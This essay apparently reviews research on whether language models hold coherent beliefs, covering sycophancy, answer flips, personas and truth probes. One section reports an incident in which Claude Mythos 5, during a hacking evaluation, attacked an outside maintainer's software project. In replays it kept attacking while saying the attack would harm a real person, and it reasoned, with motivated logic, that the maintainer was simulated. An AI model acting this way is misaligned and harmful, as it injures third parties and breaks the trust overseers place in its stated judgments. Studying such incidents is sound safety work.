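If Paris lies west of Prague, then Prague lies east of Paris. Queloz (2025) uses this example in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* to explain that truths about geography form a coherent system because they all describe one world. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one must be wrong, so a person who holds both should be less confident in each until they find the error.

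Queloz draws on a tradition called value pluralism to argue that moral truths may not fit together in this way. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that some conflict, and that no common scale or ranking settles every conflict. For example, honesty can require you to tell a friend something that kindness requires you to keep to yourself. Pluralists think discovering this conflict is no reason to doubt either requirement. If you decide to speak, the requirement to be kind still applies, and you feel this as regret. Utilitarians disagree because they think all such conflicts can be settled by comparing amounts of a single value, and Kantians typically hold that real duties can't conflict.

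If moral pluralists are right, a model that stresses honesty in one conversation and kindness in another may be right both times, and training it to stress only one would make its understanding of morality worse. Not every difference in its moral answers would then be an error.

But this defense covers the reasons for and against an act, while the verdicts on Reddit posts are overall judgments. Given the same facts and the same understanding of fault, "the poster was at fault" and "no one was at fault" can't both be correct. A pluralist could reply that some cases are too close for one verdict to be uniquely right. Queloz discusses Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. The choice between them then depends on what matters most to the person choosing. This might excuse some of the flips in close cases, where most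 flips occurred.

Pluralism can't justify GPT-4.1's change of verdict when identical instructions moved to another part of the prompt. Pluralists let the importance of a value depend on the situation, but the relevant situation is the quarrel, and moving the instructions neither changed it nor added evidence about it. Neither reply therefore explains this finding. The third-person results hold up only in part, because the new narrator may have deserved more trust. The changes of verdict after persuasive sentences are the easiest to defend, since those sentences contained new information.

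These surviving flips are still weak evidence of fragmented moral beliefs. If each format drew on its own set of moral opinions, the verdicts should differ systematically between formats. They did somewhat, with the models blaming exactly one party in 78.8% of cases when the instructions were in the system message and in 71.0% when they were not. But such shifts are modest compared with the number of flips, and no one has tested whether a model's verdicts within a format follow from a consistent set of principles. Many of the flips look more like close decisions. They better fit a remark by Bernard Williams, quoted by Queloz, that if someone's views change too often for internal reasons, they are not beliefs but "something like propositional moods".

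### Rewarding a model for arguing well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a small version of Gemma 4 to argue better, to see whether its moral judgments would become steadier. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic books and used logic software to check that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and training rewarded the ones it judged better. The researchers measured consistency afterwards on other tests.

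| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more decisive, and its verdicts depended less on the order of the options. It was about as sycophantic as before, accepted users' assumptions more often and understood fables slightly less well. Its arguments contained many more words like "must" and "should". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the nearest premise, which is often the one in the user's question. The model scored how often it accepted users' assumptions, but a larger model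 confirmed the increase. The experiment tested one small model, with one training run for each version of the method.

After training, the model's judgments of dilemmas depended less on order, but its comparisons of arguments written by people depended on it more. Its preference among the arguments changed with their order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training. A low rate of order effects on one benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a model's judgments are more consistent in general.

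The improvement didn't require training. When the researchers put four selected examples in the prompt of the untrained model, its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time. Its sycophancy also fell, to 26.8%. But it now accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, so a model whose verdicts rarely change with the order of the options can still adopt its user's assumptions.

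### When a model's judgment and conduct come apart

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute's researchers then replayed the episode in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person.

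During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real. They then gave Mythos 5 each edited summary and either let it resume its task with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

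With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped attacking only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Neither of the earlier replies helps here. Both conditions started from the same summary, so new evidence about the maintainer doesn't explain the difference. Pluralism about values doesn't explain it either, because whether the maintainer is a real person is a question of fact.

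Fragmented belief is one explanation. The information that the maintainer was real may have guided the model's answers but not its actions, much as Egan's friend knew about the power cut but went upstairs to use the computer anyway. Models often attacked without considering the harm, which fits this explanation. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked.

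But Mythos 5 may have believed throughout that it would harm someone and given more weight to finishing the task. Its beliefs would then be no more fragmented than those of a smoker who knows that smoking is dangerous. On this account, the information about the maintainer made little difference because the model gave too little weight to harming the maintainer.

Another possibility is that Mythos 5 talked itself into a different belief as it worked. It often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. All the reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid favored the view that the maintainer was simulated, a view that would have made the attack acceptable. They regard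 this as a form of motivated reasoning. The maintainer in the replay was in fact simulated, but the researchers think the model's awareness of this had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5.

Six of the seven models in this comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though it also reasoned more often that it might be in a test of its behavior. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

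To help choose between these explanations, the researchers could ask Mythos 5 the question in the middle of its task and let it continue with its answer in the context window. If it stopped after writing that the attack would harm a real person, it probably already had that information but wasn't using it. If it wrote the same answer and continued the attack without disputing it, fragmented belief would be a poor explanation of the attack.

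## Answers that change during a conversation, and which entity holds the belief

A language model that has correctly named a novel's author may abandon that answer when the user insists that someone else wrote it. *Who Flips?* measured how often frontier models abandon a right answer after reading an argument for a wrong one, but not what they answer afterward. The model might repeat the false answer, return to the right one or decline to commit. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) introduces a test of this called Knowledge Answer Divergence.

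### What a model answers after accepting a false correction

The experiment uses 1,500 factual questions from public datasets. A question counts for a model only if the model first answers it correctly in two different wordings, which helps exclude lucky guesses. A scripted user then promotes one wrong answer for up to four turns, by contradicting the model, asserting the wrong answer confidently, insisting on it and appealing to an authority. As soon as the model explicitly accepts the wrong answer, the researchers save the conversation. Each later test starts from its own copy, so no test affects another. In one test, the user asks the question again in the same conversation, and in another, the question appears in a new conversation without the earlier text.

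The researchers ran the full test on eight open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The table shows five of them. The last two columns cover only the questions on which the model changed its answer under pressure.

| Model | Gave way | Then correct in the same conversation | Correct in a fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100.0% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
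| Llama 3.2 1B | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |

The DeepSeek model and the larger Llama model gave way about equally often, so a test that measured only this would have rated them equally easy to mislead. But when asked again, the DeepSeek model gave the right answer all 62 times, while the Llama model did so 24 times out of 300. The DeepSeek model's wrong answers had no visible effect on its next reply, so it is hard to count them as beliefs. Its score in a fresh conversation was lower partly because the grader accepted only short answers, and in three of its eight failures the model gave the right answer in a full sentence.

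The comparison between the two models isn't exact, because only 67 questions qualified for the DeepSeek model, compared with 313 for Llama. The researchers also worded the final question differently in the two kinds of conversation. In a controlled version, they used 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had changed its answer under pressure, kept the final question the same and varied only the text before it.

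| Text before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, including the pressure and Llama's acceptance | 16 |
| The original question and Llama's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The pressure and Llama's response to it therefore made a large difference. Surprisingly, Llama did worse when the context included its own correct answer than when there was no earlier text, though that gap may be due to chance.

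This strong effect may be specific to small Llama models. The same comparisons for the Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Six larger models gave way 87 times in total and were then right 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a fresh one. The wording of the pressure also matters. When Dutta and Patil's team tried twelve other wordings on three models, the models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average. After ordinary disagreement, Llama 3.2 3B was right in 32 of 47 cases in the same conversation and 39 of 47 in a fresh one, a much smaller gap.

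Repeating an identical request gave the same reply every time, so noise can't explain the result of the controlled version. But an earlier run of the whole-conversation condition, with small technical differences in the requests, had produced 7 correct answers instead of 16. Getting the same reply to identical requests therefore doesn't show that a result will hold when the requests change in unintended ways.

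A model that doesn't return to the right answer may not repeat the wrong one either. In an experiment with 126 cases from five models, researchers kept the whole conversation and asked the question again. The models gave the right answer 68 times, declined to answer or hedged 36 times, repeated the wrong answer 20 times and gave some other answer twice.

### Opinions that drift as text accumulates

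A conversation can also change a model's opinions when nobody is promoting a falsehood. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a long task and then asked again. They measured stated views by having the model choose between two opposing positions, and actions by giving it a job that required choosing a software tool, where each choice implied a position.

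In two of the tasks, the model debated another model or listened to it argue the opposing view over ten rounds. These tasks used moral dilemmas and questions about whether to comply with risky requests. In the other two, the model read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures or researched them online, and was asked about policies such as gun control. The table shows how often answers changed.

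| Task between the two measurements | GPT-5, statements | GPT-5, actions | Claude Sonnet 4, statements | Claude Sonnet 4, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Online research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Many of the changes in the debates were large. GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points from its starting position on a scale from 0 to 100. But Geng and colleagues chose debate questions that models from different companies often disagree on, so the figures probably overstate how easily GPT-5 changes its mind in general. The smallest changes in the table could be noise.

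Under persuasion, statements changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. This difference may be a sign that no single belief guided both, but a single belief could also produce it, because an action can require more confidence than a statement. For example, someone might say they prefer a candidate before they are sure enough to donate. The need for more confidence could explain why GPT-5 changed more statements than actions in the debates, but not why Claude changed more actions than statements. We also can't tell from the total rates whether the same questions changed in both measurements, which a test for fragmented belief would need to establish.

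### Whether any belief withstands pressure

People hold some beliefs so firmly that they keep them even when they can't answer an argument against them. Someone who hears a proof that 2 + 2 = 5 will assume it contains a mistake, even if they can't find it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, call a belief "core" if many other beliefs depend on it, so that giving it up would require revising many others. They expect a core belief to survive social pressure and general skepticism that provide no evidence against it.

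They challenged models on five true claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested one group of eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and another group of eight available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each model and claim, they held five separate conversations in which they appealed to the model's trust in the user or argued that a system trained on data can't really know anything. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the opposing false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one.

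Every model abandoned the belief at some point. The older group typically did so within three to eight turns. Some newer models resisted the appeals to trust and pointed out flaws in the arguments, but eventually gave in to the skepticism. Sokol and colleagues conclude that these models treat even arithmetic as a claim they must defend with reasons. None kept the belief while admitting it couldn't answer the argument.

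The result is weaker than it sounds, because the study required only one success in five conversations and doesn't report how often models gave way. It also didn't test people. A philosophy student may suspend judgment about the external world during a seminar and still act as if it exists when leaving the room. Suspending judgment in this setting shows little about what would guide the student, or a model, in a different task.

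A more informative test would be whether a model that agrees the Earth is flat changes its other answers to match. In one conversation, GPT-4o did so without prompting, describing the horizon as a boundary and the sun as a lamp circling overhead. A model that believed the Earth was flat would give consistent answers like these, but so would one that was pretending well. The researchers excluded replies that the model explicitly presented as hypothetical, though they accept that a model could be pretending without saying so.

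### New evidence, another fragment or agreement with the user

A model that changes its answer during a conversation may be revising its beliefs because someone has told it something (updating on testimony). The conversation may instead have brought a different fragment of its beliefs into use. Or the model may be sycophantic, agreeing with the user while the information that guides it in other contexts stays the same.

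All of these explanations predict that the original answer will return in a fresh conversation, because the testimony, the cue for the other fragment, and the user who wanted agreement are all gone. Llama's recovery in fresh conversations therefore doesn't favor any of them. A researcher can tell them apart by starting a fresh conversation and restoring only one part of the old one.

| Explanation | Nothing restored | A reliable source makes the claim, and the user has no view | The user wants a certain answer but offers no evidence | The old setting returns without the claim |
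|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on testimony | Original answer | New answer | Original answer | Original answer |
| Switching fragments | Original answer | Original answer | Original answer | New answer |
| Agreeing with the user | Original answer | Original answer | New answer | Original answer |

Each of these predictions assumes that a model does only one of the three things, but a real model may do all three. A user's opinion is also weak evidence that the opinion is correct, so even a good reasoner might shift slightly in the third test.

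In Knowledge Answer Divergence, the wrong answers are very unlikely to have come from a fragment that already existed. The researchers chose them, and a model that knows who wrote a novel probably hasn't also stored a belief that the wrong author they picked wrote it. But the conversation could have created a new fragment. The false claim in the context window and the fact in the weights would then be separate bodies of information, and features of the final question would determine which one the model uses to answer.

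In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then had them name the capital. Changing only the wording of the request shifted some models' reliance on the stored fact by 80 percentage points or more. The false statement was the same each time, so its reliability can't explain the shift. In one older model, Pythia 2.8B, inserting an unrelated passage about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, but in several other models, unrelated text lowered the rate. However, the wordings ranged from a plain question to the opening words "Of course, the capital of", and completing such a sentence may be a different task for a model than answering a question.

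Other results fit testimony better. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, phrased thousands of false claims in 19 ways and tested whether 18 models accepted them. Models were especially likely to accept claims backed by an appeal to authority and especially unlikely to accept claims reported as the belief of somebody's brother, as we would expect if they judged the source. But commands to remember the claim and the tone people use with small children also worked well, though neither makes a claim more likely to be true.

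Dutta and colleagues tested more directly whether models weigh evidence. They used 115 cases in which one of three small models had accepted a false answer. The models gave the right answer in 108 cases when the user then stated the truth without evidence, but in only 24 when the user made a false claim and attached a verified passage that gave the true answer. They mostly followed the user's claim, whether it was true or false, even when the passage contradicted it.

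That looks like sycophancy, but the user's wishes don't seem to fully explain it either. When the researchers replaced the social pressure with a bare statement of the false claim, Llama 3.2 3B still repeated it in 26 of 52 cases, compared with 37 under pressure. This model may be best described as deferring to whatever the conversation asserts. The DeepSeek model that gave way 62 times and recovered 62 times is a clearer case of agreement without belief. In the debates between larger models, the opponent gave arguments, so it is more plausible that those models were updating on testimony.

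Telling a model to forget a conversation doesn't have the same effect as removing it. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested five combinations of models and datasets in which earlier pressure had a large lasting effect. Every conversation ended with an instruction to start afresh. The lasting effect was 0.462 with the whole conversation in place, 0.408 without the strongest turn, 0.278 without the two strongest, and nearly zero only when all the pressure was removed.

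Removing the conversation also removes anything true that the user said. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule under which a model that changes its answer must answer again in fresh conversations. In 200 cases where the user had made a genuine correction, the number of right answers fell from 163 to 0. A fresh conversation shows what guides the model without the user's information, and the resulting answer may be less accurate.

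### Whether two conversations have one believer

When a model names the wrong author in one conversation and the right one in another, it contradicts itself only if the same believer gave both answers. The answers could instead come from two believers who disagree, like two people sharing an email account.

Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he rejects the model itself, an abstract set of weights, as the candidate because it doesn't change during a conversation and its behavior varies too much across conversations for one coherent set of beliefs to explain it. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, while a single chip handles many conversations at once.

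The remaining candidate is the instance, which is the model running on one particular text. But a chatbot service may switch models partway through a conversation, for example to handle a harder question. Chalmers wants the believer to last for the whole conversation, so he identifies it with a series of successive instances that handle the same conversation, which he calls a thread.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that nothing in the conversation lasts long enough to be a believer. On his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next, and the persisting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks how the network uses earlier text. For each token, the network computes internal numbers that later steps can retrieve, and these contain more information than the words themselves. When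 Claude wrote a rhyme for "grab it", researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude had written the first word of the next line, and that it steered the line toward that ending.

For the same reason, Beckmann and Butlin attribute beliefs to the instance rather than the thread. A model that takes over a conversation from another model receives the words "His hunger" but not the plan to end the line with "rabbit". It computes its own internal numbers from the transcript and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession. If the same model moves to another server, it recomputes almost identical numbers, so the same believer can continue after the move.

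### Personas as believers

An instance can also change its apparent views without any change of model by taking on a different persona, which is a character or role with its own apparent views that a model adopts in a given context. Beckmann and Butlin use the term only for stable characters that can recur, such as the helpful assistant that companies aim for in post-training. They suggest that the believer may be a persona rather than the whole instance. Andreas similarly assigns beliefs to the authors a model represents rather than to the model itself.

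Personas would be poor candidates for holding beliefs if every prompt created a new one, but Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that there may be only a few. Models trained on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, as if the training had selected an existing character. In another study, Christina Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B play 275 roles and recorded its activations. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation between the roles, although in a Llama model it took 19. It is still uncertain whether these dimensions contain separate personas with natural boundaries or personas that shade into one another.

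Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on what sustains a persona, using a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually begun to talk as though it were conscious. They left the text unchanged but altered the stored activations for the model's earlier replies, moving them toward the ordinary assistant persona. They then asked ten times who it was. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. This suggests that the persona depended partly on those stored activations. The evidence is preliminary and comes from one model, and a change in how a model describes itself doesn't necessarily extend to its views on other subjects, such as Spain or arithmetic.

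The table shows what conflicting answers would amount to on each proposal.

| Proposed believer | Different answers in two conversations | Different answers from two personas in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer, possibly fragmented | One believer, possibly fragmented |
| The instance or thread | Two believers who disagree | One believer, possibly fragmented |
| A persona within one instance | Two believers who disagree | Two believers who disagree |
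| A persona across all of a model's conversations | One believer, possibly fragmented, if the persona is the same | Two believers who disagree |

The case of Phineas Gage raises a good objection to treating two personas in one conversation as two believers. Gage, a railroad worker, had a very different personality after an iron rod passed through his head, but people usually regard him as the same person. He kept his memories, and a new persona likewise has access to everything earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin answer that bodily continuity matters for people in a way that it may not for language models. They leave open the choice between the instance view and the two persona views.

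If a persona is a single believer across all its conversations, it can believe contradictory things. One user may credibly tell the assistant that an event happened after its training ended, while another tells it something incompatible. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But the two conversations can happen at the same time, with different information guiding the assistant in each, which fits the definition of fragmented belief used for people.

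It would be an unusual kind, though, because Lewis could settle on one view of Princeton and keep it. A researcher can copy both users' conversations into a third and ask the assistant to reconcile them, but the original conversations will continue as before. This makes it more natural to treat the conversations as separate believers when they differ only because of what their users said. When a difference comes from the weights, as with a fact that a model recalls in one direction but not the other, every instance has the same limitation, and treating the instances as separate believers doesn't remove it.

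### Branching one case into several instances

Experiments can help determine which entity's beliefs best predict the answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests how much knowing what a particular instance has already written improves these predictions. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups would score higher in a social science experiment.

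For each case, the model first wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the outcome was, without having to give a number. The researchers then continued from each piece five times and asked for a probability. With 30 cases of each kind, this gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities per model for each kind of case. They calculated what share of the variation within a case came from the piece of reasoning:

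share = variance between pieces of reasoning / (variance between pieces + variance within pieces)

The share was typically around 0.5. If the probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a share of 0.5 means that fixing the reasoning already written would reduce it to about 7 points (10 × √0.5 ≈ 7.1). Some of the remaining variation also comes from reasoning, because the model reasoned again before giving each number.

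A second version also tested decisions. The model answered 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning about a case. Three prompts asked for a probability and 13 for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The researchers used the probabilities to predict the decisions, and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the probabilities and decisions followed the same piece of reasoning. They usually still beat chance when the two followed different pieces of reasoning about the same case.

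An observer can therefore predict an instance's answers better by treating its beliefs as partly specific to that instance. The instances also have a lot in common, as expected, since they share weights and a case description. Neither the model nor the instance is the right unit for every prediction.

The figure of one half describes only the variation within a case, so it doesn't mean that half of what a model believes belongs to the instance. If a model gives most patients a 5% chance of disease and a few an 80% chance, nearly all the variation in its answers comes from differences in the information about the patients, which is available to every instance. The experiment also didn't vary the persona, so it can't show whether the instance or the persona holds the beliefs.

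It also does not show fragmented belief in the sense that fits Lewis. All the instances started from the same prompt, and by chance one stressed the patient's age and another the absence of diabetes. No cue named in advance predicts which line of reasoning an instance will take. The reasoning resembles a person's repeated guesses about the world's airports, except that an instance's reasoning stays in its context and influences its later answers.

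## What a model's internal representations of truth show

A language model that gives in to a user and names the wrong author of a novel might still represent the name as wrong in its activations, but we can't tell from its answer. For several years, researchers have looked for such a signal by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. If one signal marked truth in every situation, they could use it to find out what a model believes, whatever it answers.

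### How a truth probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure. They give Llama 3.1 8B labeled sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record its activations at the final token, where the network can draw on the whole sentence. At each of the model's 32 layers, these activations are a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe for a layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true:

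P(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *h* is the list of activations for the sentence, *μ* is the average list for the training sentences, and *w* is the list of weights. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence itself. Training adjusts *w* until true sentences get high probabilities and false sentences get low probabilities. We can picture *w* as an arrow, called the truth direction, in the space of possible activations, with true sentences lying farther along it than false ones.

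Researchers then test the probe on sentences they held back from training. They usually measure its performance with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as Ahmad and colleagues did. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives two true sentences scores of 3 and 1, and two false sentences scores of 2 and 0. The true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. A result near 0 means the probe separates true sentences from false ones but gives the false ones higher scores.

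A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might find a pattern in any data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and training four kinds of probe on the result. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomized model and 1.0 on the real one, so the pattern they found came from the model's training.

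A probe that separates true sentences from false ones could still be detecting something other than truth. The true sentences in a typical dataset are also widely believed and easy to confirm online, and a probe that responded to either property would get the same score as one that responded to truth.

### What an internal state needs in order to count as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to be treated as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

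- Accuracy: on subjects the model should know about, the representation mostly marks true statements as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: the representation gives a statement and its negation opposite marks, gives paraphrases the same mark, and also works for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: one method of reading the representation works on every subject, so a probe trained on the locations of cities also works on the sizes of numbers.
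- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces text, so altering the representation alters the text as a change of belief would.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a model's representation of truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either. The property of being believed by most Westerners behaves much like truth under negation and paraphrase, so a probe that found this property would pass many tests of coherence.

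Fragmentation most directly threatens uniformity. If a mind kept information in separate stores, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the human mind does, each store might mark truth differently, and a probe trained on one would then fail on the others. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a language model could track truth this way. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief. They also acknowledge that they require uniformity partly because researchers need a method that works on questions whose answers they don't already know.

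Whether a model marks truth in a uniform way is a separate question from whether its beliefs are fragmented. Lewis could have used the same mental mark for truth on the street and on the train but put it on different claims about north. A person could also mark truths about numbers differently from truths about cities without holding conflicting beliefs. Checking whether a probe transfers from one subject to another therefore tests whether the model has one way of marking truth. To find out whether the model marks different things as true in different situations, as Lewis did, researchers have to keep the statement the same and change the context.

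### Whether one truth direction works across domains

In the most thorough test of transfer, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The probes failed mostly on two other datasets, both about lying.

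The first dealt with sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and gave a different answer. If the model switched from its first answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth were barely better than guessing at telling these lies from honest answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the sycophancy data itself scored above 0.95.

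Some of these answers may not have been lies. The opinion of someone with a doctorate in the subject is evidence, and a model that has accepted that opinion is not lying when it repeats it. If Llama took its final answer to be true in both the honest and the sycophantic cases, a probe for truth should score close to 0.5. The probe trained on sycophancy shows that the activations differ between the two cases, but the difference could arise because Llama changed its answer, not because it represents the new answer as false.

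In the second dataset, a user told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. The probes trained on ordinary statements again scored about 0.55 on this dataset. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rate false statements higher than true ones.

### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

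When a probe trained to detect truth in one domain failed in another, earlier researchers often concluded that the model has several separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues object that the probe could have missed a direction shared across domains, because a probe learns to use whatever works in the domain it is trained on.

Suppose, for example, that one number in a model's activations is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, in all domains. A second number is 3 for true statements about cities and −3 for false ones, but in sycophantic conversations it varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 5. If we set a probe's weights to the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, the second number gets three times the weight of the first. In sycophantic conversations, the random variation in the second number then outweighs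 the information in the first, and the probe's AUROC is only about 0.54. A probe that used only the first number would have an AUROC of 1 in both domains.

Training on both domains at once solves the problem in this example, because relying on the second number then causes errors. It also worked on Llama, where a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain.

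However, this success doesn't prove that the model has one general representation of truth. A probe can add together several narrow directions that each matter in only one domain, and the 8,192 numbers in each layer of Llama 70B leave plenty of room for this. A better test would train the probe on all but one domain, then test it on the one left out. The probe should still work there if it found a shared direction, but would fail if it had only combined narrow ones.

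The joint probe also can't be tracking whether statements are true. To succeed on every dataset, it has to give high scores both to true statements about triangles and to false statements by a model that has agreed to act dishonestly. The property these statements share is closer to being appropriate in the circumstances.

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific truth directions by removing information from the activations. They found a direction that separated true from false in all domains, removed it, and repeated the process until they had five. After also removing directions that only some domains shared, they could still find directions that worked in one domain but were close to chance in all the others. In a separate experiment, they erased the information that separated true from false in one domain. Probes trained on the remaining information transferred to some domains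 but failed completely on others. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, with most of the capacity in directions that three to six domains share.

They also found a way to predict when a probe will transfer. Researchers usually compare two directions *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them, which gives every dimension equal importance. But activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, and a disagreement between two probes about the remaining dimensions hardly affects their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance of the test data, Σ:

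cosΣ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. So if a report relies on the ordinary cosine to show that truth directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, it is weak evidence of separate notions of truth.

### Whether the model uses these directions

A direction that separates true from false statements may have no effect on the model's answers. To test this, the same team added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer), where both answers were of the same type, such as two people's names.

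Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Relative to the wrong answer, the right one became about 5% more likely with the specific directions and about 7% less likely with the general direction. These effects seldom change an answer. The test also put the general direction at a disadvantage, because it covered only facts and that direction mixes information about facts with information about sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more. The less uniform representations therefore best meet the condition of use, but the effects are too small to be strong evidence.

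Post-training may have made the representations less uniform. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all except the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. The separation could equally result from the sycophancy, since training that rewards agreement would favor representing agreement separately from truth. Even in the base models, probes trained on other statements had difficulty detecting sycophantic answers.

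### Rewording, layers and instructions

Transfer experiments train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead trained new probes on each altered version of the text, which avoided the problem of badly chosen directions. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the text into French and Spanish. If a new probe can't separate true statements from false ones, the activations no longer contain the information in a form that such a probe can detect.

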